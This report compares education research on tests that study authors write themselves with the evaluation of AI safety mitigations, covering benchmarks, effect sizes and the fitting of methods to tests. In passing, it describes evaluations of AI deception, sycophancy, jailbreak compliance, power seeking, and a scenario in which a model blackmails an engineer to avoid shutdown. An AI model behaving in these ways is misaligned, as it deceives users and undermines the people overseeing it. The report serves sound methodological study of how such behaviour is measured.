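# Do AI safety mitigations look better when their authors write the test?

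## Interventions, outcome measures and who writes them

When education researchers try a new way of teaching, they need a test to measure whether pupils learned more. They may write the test themselves or use an existing one, such as a state exam. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, pooled results from 32 trials and found effects 0.14 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers had written than on independently developed ones.

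People who work on AI safety find ways to make a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, lie less often or refuse dangerous requests more often. They then need a test to show that the fix works, and they often write it themselves. The question is whether a fix looks better on a test its authors wrote than on one somebody else wrote, and if so, why.

### Trials and effect sizes

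An intervention is whatever the researchers change, such as a reading programme, extra tutoring or a new maths curriculum. In a randomized trial, they choose at random which pupils, classes or schools get it. The rest form the comparison group and usually carry on with ordinary lessons. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a gap between them at the end probably comes from the intervention.

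The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education studies for the US government, distinguishes outcomes from outcome measures in version 5.0 of its handbook. An outcome is the knowledge, skill or behaviour that researchers hope to change, and an outcome measure is the instrument they use to collect data on it. If the outcome is reading comprehension, for example, the measure might be thirty questions about six short passages, with an answer key. A programme can raise scores on those questions without improving comprehension much, which is the main reason people worry about who wrote them.

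Tests have different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. Suppose pupils in a new reading programme average 64 out of 100 on a test and the comparison group averages 60. Scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points, which is roughly how far a typical pupil sits from the average. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by that spread:

(64 − 60) / 20 = 0.20 SD

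Suppose the same pupils also sit a state exam marked out of 30. The averages are 16.2 and 15.6, and the SD is 6, so the effect size is 0.6 / 6, or 0.10 SD. This is half the first figure, although the programme and the pupils are the same.

Effects of this size are normal in education. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, quote a median effect of 0.10 SD on broad tests and 0.17 SD on narrow ones. A difference of 0.10 SD between two tests can therefore be as large as the whole effect of a typical programme.

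### Own and independent measures

An own measure is an outcome measure that comes from the people who designed or are studying the intervention. An independent measure comes from people with no stake in the intervention.

Researchers define an independent measure in slightly different ways. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023), in *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, looked at whether the group that developed a measure might have had a stake in the intervention. Gilbert and Soland counted a measure as independent if nobody had developed it specifically for the study, and when the records were unclear, they assumed the researchers had written it. Under the What Works Clearinghouse's rules, a test that a study's authors wrote can become independent once other researchers use it, but a test that a developer created to accompany a programme never becomes independent for judging that developer's own programmes.

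The rule about use is hard to apply to AI, where the people studying a fix are usually the people who developed it, and where one laboratory's test can become the standard for everyone. Wide use makes a test harder to skew in its authors' favour, because other people know how models score on it, but it doesn't change what the authors had in mind when they wrote the questions. The test is therefore still their own measure when they use it on their own work.

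### Mitigations, benchmarks and failure rates

AI and education researchers use the word "alignment" differently. Much current AI safety research uses the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). In education, alignment is how closely a test follows what teachers taught. Education researchers describe a test as over-aligned when it follows the lessons so closely that it favours the pupils who had them. From here on, this report uses "match" for the education sense.

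A mitigation is a change to an AI system meant to reduce an unwanted behaviour. It might be further training, a filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model, or a direct edit to the numbers inside the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule. It serves the same purpose as the test in a school trial.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worked on ten unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. As is common, they scored the model on each benchmark, which averaged about 200 items, then trained it and scored it again. A fixed rule marked some of the answers, and a second language model, acting as judge, marked the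 free-form ones. They also checked that the model's general knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions had not collapsed, because a model that refused every request would pass any jailbreak benchmark but be useless.

The comparison group in a study like this is the same model without the mitigation, answering the same questions. Each answer is often marked as a pass or a fail. Unlike a classroom study, such a study has no spread of pupils' scores from which to calculate a standard deviation, and readers can understand a percentage without conversion. Papers on mitigations therefore tend to report the change in the failure rate, which is the share of items on which the model misbehaves.

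In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text. For some models they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. To test the models, they had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. On the larger of two sets of questions, the model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them.

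That is a fall of 36 percentage points. It is also a fall of four fifths, because 36 is 80% of 45. Chen and colleagues prefer a figure of this relative sort, which they call the closed fraction: the improvement in the score divided by the largest improvement possible. If the score is the percentage of aligned choices, the sum for Tice and colleagues' result is

(91 − 55) / (100 − 55) = 0.80

On the smaller set of questions, misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. That drop is slightly smaller than the one on the larger set in percentage points (34 against 36), but larger as a closed fraction (0.85 against 0.80). Anyone who says a mitigation did better on one benchmark than on another therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

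The starting rate also matters, because a model that misbehaves on 5% of items cannot improve by more than 5 percentage points. For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues chose the small open model with the most room to improve. This is a sensible way to test whether a method has any effect, but it means their figures come from models that behaved rather badly to begin with.

### Authorship, fitting and scoring

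Three facts about a test are easy to confuse: who wrote it, whether the intervention and the test were fitted to each other, and who ran the study and marked the answers.

In education, a test usually fits an intervention closely because someone wrote it around the lessons, but a test written independently can fit just as closely. In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, Slavin and Madden (2009) imagine a programme that teaches algebra to sixth graders while the comparison classes have not started the subject. A standardized algebra test would favour the programme even if its publisher were independent. Slavin and Madden call such a measure treatment-inherent because it covers content that only one group has studied. They also accept that a test written by the experimenters can be fair, provided both groups study the same content and differ only in the teaching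 method.

In AI, researchers often fit the method to the measure instead, adjusting the method until its score on an existing benchmark goes up. They call this tuning or hill-climbing. Chen and colleagues did it deliberately and on a large scale. They ran AI agents as researchers, five at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method and received a score. For deception, the scores came from three parts of MASK, a public benchmark from another team that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it holds to be true. The agents never saw the test questions, but they knew the benchmark's name and the model's starting score. The winning method was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores pushes the result upwards. The agents had fitted their method to MASK even though it was an independent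 measure.

To check the results without that fitting, Chen and colleagues used DeceptionBench, another outside benchmark, and hid its existence from the agents. A held-out benchmark is one that plays no part in developing or tuning a mitigation. In practice, benchmarks are held out to different degrees. For power seeking, the held-out test was a group of unseen games from the same benchmark on which the agents had been trying to raise their scores. The agents never had the held-out scores, but Chen and colleagues used them to choose which of the leading methods to test further.

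Tice and colleagues wrote both sets of dilemmas themselves, so comparing the sets can show whether it matters that the documents match the questions, but not whether authorship matters. For each of the 2,671 questions in the larger set, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which AI systems behave well in similar situations. They generated none for the 1,503 questions in the smaller set. The failure rate dropped only slightly further on the larger set, which suggests that the match did not account for most of the improvement. In a companion experiment, the added documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and only the questions they matched were affected. Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on those questions and stayed at 40% on the others.

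A measure written by a method's own developers can also be older than the method. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an evaluation built on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods that the company worked on afterwards, so nobody could have designed the 2025 evaluation to favor them.

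The researchers could still shape the training to the test, and they tried that first. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant meets a very similar temptation and does not give in. The misalignment rate, averaged over three scenarios, fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% with transcripts in which the assistant was also more likely to reason about its ethics and values. The researchers then tried conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. A much smaller amount of this data produced the same improvement, though the researchers also compared versions of it by their scores on this same test. Freezing a benchmark's questions does not stop researchers from adjusting their method to suit them.

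Who runs a study is a separate question from who writes its test. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared evaluations of the same education programmes and found that average effects were 1.7 times as large when the developer had carried out or paid for the study. They could not establish the cause, but they found some evidence that developers bury disappointing results, which a developer can do as easily with a state exam as with its own test.

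Whoever runs an AI benchmark also makes many small decisions about it. When a full benchmark took longer than about half an hour, Chen and colleagues ran a sample of it or changed the judge. HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, uses a specially trained model to grade answers. For benchmarks like this, they substituted a stronger model after checking that it reproduced the original grading. The team testing the mitigation therefore picked the judge, although the questions still came from outsiders.

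Their last test was less independent. It used Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the results. Chen and colleagues set the scenario instructions and a ten-point marking scale for each behaviour in the study. They did not use the Petri scores to select anything in the main experiment, so this was probably their least fitted measure, even though they had written more of it than of any other.

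In all three of these AI studies, the team that developed the mitigation also ran the tests, including any that outsiders had written. Comparing the team's own measures with independent ones within such a paper therefore doesn't remove any bias that comes from the team running both.

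## What education trials found

In 2008 the What Works Clearinghouse gave its highest rating, "positive effects", to Daisy Quest, software that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. Most of the tests behind that rating covered skills nobody had taught the comparison children. One test ran on a computer and closely followed the software's activities, which those children had never seen. Slavin and Madden thought this was unfair and went back through the Clearinghouse's reviews to find out how much difference such tests made.

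### Tests of content that one group never studied

Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2011, draws on reviews of beginning reading and of elementary and middle school maths. They took every study in which they found a treatment-inherent measure, seven in maths and ten in reading. To decide which measures counted, they used four rules from the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a series of reviews that Slavin helped to write:

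1. If only the treated group learned a skill, every test of that skill is treatment-inherent.
2. Otherwise, a standardized test is treatment-independent, and so is any other test that neither the developer nor the experimenter made.
3. A test that the developer or experimenter made is treatment-independent if both groups studied the same content and differed only in how their teachers taught it. If the content differed, the test is treatment-inherent.
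4. If the treated group had a lot of practice with an unusual way of answering, such as a computerized test that adapts to each pupil, and the comparison group had none, tests in that format are treatment-inherent.

An experimenter's own test can therefore pass as independent under the third rule, but Slavin and Madden say that researchers or publishers wrote most of the inherent tests. For example, studies of the Accelerated Reader programme routinely use STAR, a computerized test that the programme also uses to check pupils' progress.

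In maths, the average effect was +0.45 SD on treatment-inherent measures and −0.03 SD on treatment-independent ones. In reading, the averages were +0.51 and +0.06 SD. Pupils in the programmes had learned what they were taught, but they did about as well as pupils who weren't in them on tests that were fair to both groups.

Some of the studies used only inherent measures, so these averages come from partly different sets of trials. The table below includes only the ten trials that used both kinds of measure. Where a trial had several measures of one kind, the table gives their average.

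| Programme | Year | Subject | Treatment-inherent (SD) | Treatment-independent (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition Mathematics | 1986 | Maths | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| UCSMP Algebra | 1992 | Maths | +0.28 | −0.13 |
| Connected Mathematics | 2002 | Maths | +0.27 | −0.20 |
| Transition Mathematics, second edition | 2005 | Maths | +0.32 | −0.26 |
| UCSMP Algebra | 2006 | Maths | +0.84 | +0.12 |
| Early Intervention in Reading | 1991 | Reading | +1.10 | +0.47 |
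| Daisy Quest | 1995 | Reading | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| Daisy Quest | 2001 | Reading | +0.85 | −0.46 |
| Read Naturally | 2002 | Reading | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| PALS | 2003 | Reading | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The inherent figure is higher in all ten trials, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gap ranges from 0.08 SD for Read Naturally to 1.31 SD for the later Daisy Quest trial. Four of the five maths trials tested courses from the University of Chicago School Mathematics Project (UCSMP), which also published three of the reports. Slavin and Madden also sorted the measures themselves, after the Clearinghouse had published the effect sizes and Slavin had criticized it for including inherent measures.

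They do not treat the higher figures as mistakes. They imagine a trial in which pupils who study Latin score 2.0 SD above a comparison group on a Latin test and no higher on an English vocabulary test. Both results would be correct, but a reviewer who averaged them would report an effect of 1.0 SD, which would describe neither result. The Latin result would show only that pupils who study Latin learn some Latin. Anyone who wanted schools to teach Latin would still have to argue that it was worth knowing or show that it improved something else.

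### The Daisy Quest trial

The later Daisy Quest trial, which Mitchell and Fox published in 2001, had three groups of children in kindergarten and first grade. One group used the software. Another used maths and drawing programs and had no lessons on the sounds in words. Teachers taught the third group the Daisy Quest content without computers. All three took the same four tests, which were specific to what Daisy Quest covers.

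The children who used the software scored 0.85 SD higher than the untaught children and 0.46 SD lower than the children with a teacher. Under Slavin and Madden's first rule, the tests were treatment-inherent in the comparison with the untaught children, because those children had never studied the content. The tests were treatment-independent in the comparison with the children who had a teacher, because both groups had studied it.

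If scores were about equally spread out in each group, the teacher's pupils finished roughly 1.3 SD ahead of the untaught ones (0.85 + 0.46). The software's 0.85 SD lead over the untaught group is therefore not very impressive. A school deciding whether to buy the software would learn more from its −0.46 SD result against the teacher.

The two comparisons used the same questions but different comparison groups, so who wrote the tests cannot explain why one result was positive and the other negative. Testing an AI mitigation only against the same model without it is like comparing the software only with the untaught children. If researchers train a model to refuse a certain kind of request and then test it on such requests, a large improvement shows that the training had an effect, but not that the new method works better than the usual way of training a model to refuse.

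The −0.46 is also one of only six figures behind Slavin and Madden's reading average of +0.06 on independent measures, even though it compares the software with a good alternative rather than with ordinary lessons. Without it, that average rises to +0.17. In the other nine trials in the table, the gap between the two kinds of measure averages about 0.39 SD, which is still more than twice the effect of a typical programme.

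### Larger collections of trials

Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education*, examined 645 studies from 12 recent reviews of preschool, reading, maths and science programmes. Effects were about twice as large on measures made by the experimenters as on independent ones. They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports.

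These features often occur together. A researcher with a new idea might try it in six classrooms, visit every week to help the teachers, write a test of what the lessons covered and publish the result if it is good. A school district that evaluates a programme in sixty schools will probably use the state exam and file a report regardless of the result. If the researcher finds twice the effect that the district does, the reason may be the test or the weekly visits.

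Cheung and Slavin used regression to separate the features, which in effect compares studies that differ in one recorded feature and are alike in the others. Every feature still made a difference. Neitzel and colleagues reached a compatible result in 2018 with the Clearinghouse's data, according to an abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). Effects shrank as trials got larger, even after they allowed for the type of outcome measure, the research design and the type of intervention. Small trials and own measures therefore each seem to go with larger effects, independently of the other.

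Regression can adjust only for what somebody recorded. A reviewer can find the number of pupils in a report but may have little idea how much help the teachers had or what the comparison classes were doing. Researchers who teach unusual content have a good reason to write their own test, because no existing test covers it, and their comparison group is also less likely to have studied it. Some of the doubling on experimenter-made tests could therefore come from the same source as the +0.85 in the Daisy Quest trial, in which case it would have appeared no matter who wrote the questions.

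A better comparison uses two tests that the same pupils took in the same trial. Wolf and Harbatkin made this comparison where they could. They worked with 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes from the Clearinghouse's database, according to EdCentral, a website that summarizes education research. The studies covered reading, behaviour, and science, technology, engineering and maths. Wolf and Harbatkin sorted the outcome measures into four types:

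- independent and broad, for tests of a whole subject
- independent and narrow, for tests of one part of a subject
- researcher measures, which a study's authors created
- developer measures, which the programme's developer created

Effects were larger on the researcher and developer measures than on the independent ones, even after Wolf and Harbatkin controlled for study quality and programme characteristics. They concluded that the difference did not come from better-run studies, different kinds of pupils or teachers who followed the programme more faithfully.

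They also fitted models with study fixed effects, which give each study its own baseline. Anything that is the same for every measure in a trial, such as the pupils, the teachers, the programme and the size of the trial, then drops out of the comparison. This removes most of the confounding that readers of Cheung and Slavin might worry about. But only studies with both kinds of measure can contribute to the comparison. There were 67 of these, or 18% of the total, and only 50 used both kinds to test the same area, such as literacy.

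Even in those studies, the researchers chose which test to use for each skill. They might write their own test for the skill they expected to improve most and use existing tests for the rest. The gap in results would then partly reflect their correct guess about where the programme would work. Fixed effects cannot remove this influence, because the expected improvement differs between measures within the same trial.

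Wolf and Harbatkin also had trouble telling whether studies' own measures were narrow or broad, because studies often don't include the test itself, so they split only the independent measures this way. A study's own measure may show a larger effect partly because it tests fewer skills, and an independent test of the same skills might show a larger effect too. Sims and colleagues found typical effects of 0.10 SD on broad tests and 0.17 SD on narrow ones, which suggests that narrowness by itself increases the measured effect.

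To see whether the two kinds of measure capture the same thing, Wolf and Harbatkin looked at the correlation between them. Any test contains some random error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. They used the average reliability in the Clearinghouse's data, 0.845, for both kinds:

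corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(0.845 × 0.845) = observed correlation / 0.845

This raises the correlation by about 18%. Even so, they concluded that a trial's own tests and independent tests measure abilities that overlap only slightly. A trial's result on its own test is therefore a poor guide to the result it would get on a state exam, even after subtracting the average gap between the two.

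### Studies that developers ran or paid for

Wolf and colleagues found effects 1.7 times as large in studies that developers ran or paid for as in other studies. They controlled for other features of the studies and programmes, and also found evidence against the explanation that developers simply evaluate better programmes.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that developers find it easier to withhold bad results. A government agency or foundation that pays for a trial expects a report even if the programme failed, but a developer can leave a disappointing report unpublished, or publish it without the measures that showed no effect. They recommend that researchers register their plans before a trial begins, which makes it easier to notice unreported results.

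The 1.7 and Cheung and Slavin's doubling could partly reflect the same exaggeration, because developers who run a trial may also use their own tests in it. Multiplying the two figures to get the total exaggeration in a developer's study would therefore be wrong.

### How far the studies overlap

Slavin was an author of three of these four papers and gave feedback on the fourth, by Wolf and Harbatkin, who describe their article as building on his work. All the papers except Cheung and Slavin's used the Clearinghouse's reviews as their data, so a trial that the Clearinghouse had accepted by 2008 could appear in all three. Wolf and Harbatkin point out that the Clearinghouse chooses studies for various reasons and that its collection may not be representative. They did not register their analysis in advance, but they have published their data and code, so others can check the result.

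A 2021 meta-analysis of educational apps by J. Kim and colleagues, which Gilbert and Soland cite, offers some support. It found larger effects on researchers' own measures, even after accounting for the kind of skill. Gilbert and Soland found their 0.14 SD gap in a separately assembled set of 32 trials, many of them outside the United States.

Gilbert and Soland's figure comes almost entirely from comparing different trials. Only one of the 32 trials, in Liberia, used both kinds of measure. Its researchers wrote the literacy and maths tests, and the independent measure was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of reasoning puzzles. A dozen of the other independent results come from two publications, one on schools in India and one on American kindergartens. If those programmes were weak, or the schools difficult to work in, the gap would look larger for reasons unrelated to the tests.

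The direction of the difference is therefore much better established than its size. Effects are larger on researchers' own measures in both small and large collections of trials, and within single trials. But estimates of the gap range from 0.14 SD to a doubling of the effect, and the 0.39 SD from Slavin and Madden's table is for treatment-inherent measures, where a large gap is least surprising.

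### What review bodies now accept

In the Clearinghouse's 2008 reviews, a programme's rating could depend on a single test. Slavin and Madden report that Everyday Mathematics earned the only "potentially positive" rating in elementary maths based on one trial, whose researcher-made test covered a form of geometry that the comparison classes had not studied. Saxon Math was one of only two programmes with the top rating in middle school maths. It received that rating because of an effect of 0.65 SD on a test written around the programme, although several other studies had found almost no effect on conventional tests.

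The Clearinghouse has since changed its procedures and now deals separately with tests that match the lessons too closely and tests that come from interested parties. The rule on close matches, in the What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0* (2022), covers "overaligned" measures, such as a test built on reading passages or vocabulary that only the treated pupils had used. Reviewers reject such measures, and a study fails if it has no other acceptable measure.

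The rule has an exception for material that somebody has to teach. Children can't recite the alphabet unless they have learned it, so a test of the alphabet is acceptable even if the comparison group had no lessons on it. Reading comprehension is different, because children can improve it without studying any particular set of passages. The exception makes the rule more lenient than Slavin and Madden's first rule, which would exclude the alphabet test. The leaders of each review team decide which tests are acceptable. Under the current handbook, they might well accept some of the Daisy Quest tests on the grounds that children need to be taught to hear the sounds in words. They would probably reject the computerized test that copied the software's activities, because the handbook also counts familiarity with a test's format as an unfair advantage.

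The What Works Clearinghouse's current *Study Review Protocol* (2025) allows only independent measures to supply a study's main findings in most areas of literacy and maths, and for broad tests of achievement. Reviewers still report results from other measures, but as supplementary findings, which do not count towards the rating of a programme's effectiveness. Before treating a researcher's test as independent, they look for at least two studies that used it, by research teams that do not overlap or include the programme's developer. A test like the one in the Everyday Mathematics trial could no longer determine a study's rating.

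Evidence for ESSA, a website at Johns Hopkins University, where Slavin and Madden worked, used to be stricter. It rates school programmes against the evidence standards in the Every Student Succeeds Act, a 2015 US law. Under its *Standards and Procedures* (2024), "tests made by the researchers or developers themselves are not acceptable". It also rejected tests of content that only the treated group had studied, whoever had written them.

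The website dropped the blanket ban in June 2026. Evidence for ESSA's *Standards and Procedures* (2026) still calls for standardized or otherwise independent measures, but a study can now use its own measure if its authors give evidence that it is reliable and valid, and show that its design, selection and scoring are "unlikely to advantage the intervention group". They should also explain why no independent measure would do. The website still bans tests of material unique to the programme, and tests that a pupil's own teacher or tutor gives individually just for the study.

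The new rule makes authors responsible for showing that their test is fair, which is sensible because Wolf and Harbatkin found that studies often left the test out. It also makes the reviewers' job harder, because they must now judge whether the questions favour one group instead of only checking who wrote the test. If reviewers are satisfied, the outcome rules don't limit the programme to a lower rating for using the authors' own test, so a significant result on that test could help the programme reach the top category.

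The Clearinghouse restricts authors' own measures only where recognized independent tests are fairly plentiful. In science, social studies and writing, a study's main finding can still come from a test its authors wrote, provided the test is reliable and reviewers do not consider it overaligned.

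## Three views of the gap

Most education researchers accept that trials report larger effects on tests written by the researchers running them, but they disagree about what readers should do with those results. Some would leave them out of reviews, while others think such tests are often the only ones sensitive enough to find a real improvement. Work on algorithms suggests a third view, that who wrote a test matters less than whether anyone used it while developing the method.

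### The case for excluding own measures

Slavin and Madden compare a review of teaching programmes to a consumer magazine's report on cars or refrigerators. Readers want to choose between products, so the test has to be fair to every product. Slavin and Madden would therefore exclude results on content that only one group studied, or at least report them separately. They also worry that if reviewers count such results, developers will commission studies that report little else.

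Researchers often defend their own tests as reliable and valid. One of the people behind Evidence for ESSA replies in a HuffPost blog post that this is beside the point. A reliable test gives the same answer each time, and a valid one, as test manuals usually define it, agrees with other tests of the same skill. Suppose a programme teaches forty unusual words, and the researchers then test those words on pupils who took the programme and pupils who didn't. Pupils with large vocabularies will probably do better in both groups, so the test may well agree with other vocabulary tests, but it will still favour the pupils who were taught the words. The writer accepts that such a test can show whether pupils are progressing through the programme, but calls it "worse than worthless" for evaluating the programme against another. Evidence for ESSA's 2026 rules partly address this complaint by asking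 for evidence of fairness too.

People who would exclude researchers' own measures can still accept that independent ones are imperfect. An article in Education Week (2012) says that a multiple-choice science test can understate what pupils learned, but that it is a bigger problem when experimenters fit tests to their own programme. There is also a practical argument. Schools and policymakers have to improve results on independent tests, so Wolf and Harbatkin question whether they should base decisions on any other kind.

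Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, make a similar case about algorithms. They describe twelve years in which researchers introduced new ways to classify patients from gene-activity data in hundreds of papers, almost always claiming to beat the existing methods. They suspect the comparisons were biased, though steady progress could produce the same record. Authors can pick data sets on which their method does well, or report the settings that favour it. They may also search for programming errors when their own method does badly, but accept a rival method's poor result even when an error caused it. They can do much of this unintentionally.

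Boulesteix and Eugster still want authors to publish these comparisons, which show that a method can work in practice. They liken the comparisons to the early phases of drug testing, which nobody would accept as the only evidence for a treatment. To decide which method is best, they want a neutral comparison, in which reasonably impartial authors with no new method to promote compare existing ones. Their argument supports discounting authors' results rather than ignoring them, and it concerns who runs a study more than who writes its test.

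### The case for sensitive measures

Slavin and Madden themselves give a good example for the other side. They imagine a researcher who has pupils repeat famous biology experiments, such as Pasteur's work against spontaneous generation. A general science test might not measure what the pupils learned. A test on those experiments would, but the comparison group would have had no chance to learn the answers. Slavin and Madden suggest that the researcher could reasonably give both tests, as long as no reviewer averages the results.

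Someone who wants to know whether the new lessons worked could reply that the general test is the misleading one. A test can only detect improvement in the material it covers. The Institute of Education Sciences (2025), which runs the Clearinghouse, points out that state tests vary in how much of an intervention's content they cover. They can also differ from a study's own test in timing, reliability and how much the result matters to test-takers. A smaller effect on a state test therefore doesn't prove that the effect on the study's own test was inflated.

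A standardized test can fail to detect improvement even when it covers the right subject. Francis, Kulesz and colleagues (2022) compared a researcher-made reading test for grade 8 with a widely used standardized one and found the two quite similar. They then simulated interventions of different strengths and found that the standardized test could have trouble detecting small to moderate effects, depending on the pupils' range of ability. This can happen, for example, when most of the questions are too hard for weak readers, who get them wrong both before and after they improve.

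Sims and colleagues think the right measure depends on the purpose of the trial. A researcher testing a theory, for example that pupils understand a proof better if they explain it to themselves, mainly needs to know whether the effect goes in the predicted direction. A narrow test makes the effect easier to see. The sample a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect size, so if other things are equal, moving from a typical effect on a broad test (0.10 SD) to a typical one on a narrow test (0.17 SD) reduces the number of pupils by almost two thirds:

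(0.10 / 0.17)² ≈ 0.35

Broad tests are supposed to compensate by letting people compare programmes, but most programmes can't be ranked on them anyway. Sims and colleagues report that in large government and foundation trials the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, is typically 0.24 SD wide, which is 2.4 times the typical effect on a broad test. This is a strong argument for narrow measures, but not for every one. A test copied from the lesson worksheets would also produce large effects and need few pupils, but it might provide very little evidence about the theory.

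Slavin and Madden report that leaders of the Clearinghouse, including Rebecca Herman and Russ Whitehurst, argued in 2006 that there is no clear line between a fair test and one that matches the lessons too closely. A vocabulary test might use the same words and sentences as the lessons, the same words in new sentences, related words, or words from anywhere in the dictionary, with each option a looser match than the one before. Slavin and Madden reply that their four rules usually settle the matter, although reviewers sometimes have to discuss difficult cases.

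Herman's later advice was closer to theirs. Song and Herman (2010) say that an outcome measure should focus on skills that both groups were taught. They are most concerned when the treated pupils have already seen the test itself, such as a vocabulary worksheet completed in class. But they accept a very narrow measure if the intervention targets a narrow skill and the researchers claim nothing broader. So the two sides agree about the extremes and disagree mostly about tests in between.

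The same argument applies to AI. Suppose a safety benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 20 of which test whether a model agrees with a user's mistake, and the model fails all 20. A mitigation that fixes 15 of those failures greatly reduces that behaviour, but the overall failure rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. The team developing the mitigation would have good reason to write a longer test of the behaviour it is trying to change.

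### The case against fitting

Boulesteix and Eugster's most subtle concern is that when researchers tune a method, some of the changes that raise its score make it better in general, while others suit only the data they are using, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. This concern applies no matter who wrote the test.

A simple calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on some kind of prompt, and a team tries 20 versions of a mitigation, none of which has any effect. The benchmark has 200 items, so the standard error, or typical chance error, of each measured failure rate is

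√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The best of 20 independent results will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 5.3 points, better than the truth, whoever wrote the 200 items. The team would report that its mitigation had cut failures from 20% to about 15%, a reduction of a quarter, even though the mitigation had no effect. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so luck usually contributes less than this.

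Publication can have the same effect across teams. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams testing the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by chance, and the tenth gets one by tuning its method to the data. Readers see only the two favourable papers.

Machine-learning researchers usually guard against this problem by keeping some test data out of training. Careful researchers also avoid testing on it repeatedly, because scores alone can be enough to fit a method to a test, as they were for Chen and colleagues' AI agents.

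Security researchers have another reason to distrust a fixed test. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak filter should withstand attackers who have studied it. The attacks on a list of old jailbreaks aren't adapted to the filter as those attackers' would be, so a good score may overstate the protection, whether the filter's developers or their rivals compiled the list.

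People who hold this view can still expect larger effects on measures that a team writes itself. A team that writes its own benchmark has it before anyone else, knows every question and can run it as often as it likes. The team may also write the questions after seeing what its method does well, which fits the test to the method. Authorship and fitting are easier to separate in AI than in education, because a team can tune its method on someone else's benchmark and use its own only for the final test.

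### A paper with a new mitigation and a new benchmark

Imagine a team trains a model not to agree with users' mistakes and publishes a benchmark for this in the same paper. Failures on the benchmark fall from 40% to 10%. Someone who would exclude measures a team wrote itself would wait for results on an independent benchmark before believing that the method works this well. Someone who favours sensitive measures would accept the result as evidence about the kind of mistake the benchmark tests, if the paper claimed no more than that. Someone worried about fitting would ask how many versions the team tried and whether it used the benchmark to choose between them.

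They would also expect different results from further tests:

| Further test | If own measures inflate results | If broad tests miss real changes | If fitting inflates results |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside benchmark that the team never used | Smaller improvement | Similar on the same kind of mistake, smaller on a wider range | Smaller if the team tuned on its own benchmark, otherwise similar |
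| New questions that the same authors write in the same style, after finishing the method | Similar improvement | Similar improvement | Smaller if the team tuned on the original questions |
| An outside benchmark that the team tuned on, and an own benchmark that it held out | Larger improvement on the own benchmark | Larger on the benchmark closer to the target behaviour | Larger on the outside benchmark |

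People are most likely to run the test on an outside benchmark, but this is the least useful test for telling the explanations apart, because any of them could account for a smaller improvement there. New questions from the original authors would help to isolate fitting. To separate the other two explanations, outsiders could write questions about exactly the same kind of mistake without seeing the method or its results. If the improvement were still smaller on their questions, a difference in breadth would be a poor explanation.

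### What the disagreement depends on

The extra improvement on a team's own measure could be real but narrow, or it could be an artefact. It would be real but narrow if the team trained its model on mistakes about history and the model became better at correcting those but no better at correcting mistakes about medicine. It would be an artefact if the model had learned to disagree whenever a user writes "I'm pretty sure", which is how the benchmark's questions begin. The model would then contradict users who were right. Slavin and Madden's argument doesn't depend on which explanation is correct, because they would leave even a real gain in Latin out of a review of English vocabulary. The difference matters much more to a developer who wants to know what the training did.

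A finding about pupils also may not carry over to algorithms. Sims and colleagues put the average cost of a trial by the Education Endowment Foundation, a large English funder, at around £500,000, so nobody repeats one twenty times to find the best version of a lesson. A team with a small model can run a benchmark twenty times in a day, which should make fitting a bigger problem for algorithms. But some things that might raise scores in a classroom, such as a teacher who knows what is on the test and gives pupils extra practice, have no direct equivalent when a program runs on a fixed data set.

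The gap might be different for safety mitigations than for other algorithms. A paper that introduces both a benchmark and a mitigation is more striking if existing models fail badly and the new method fixes those failures, so researchers have a reason to choose questions that leave a lot of room for their particular method to help. But safety researchers also have a reason to write difficult tests, since a failure they overlook could hurt someone. Their own benchmark might therefore be harder than the public ones, and the mitigation could look worse on it.

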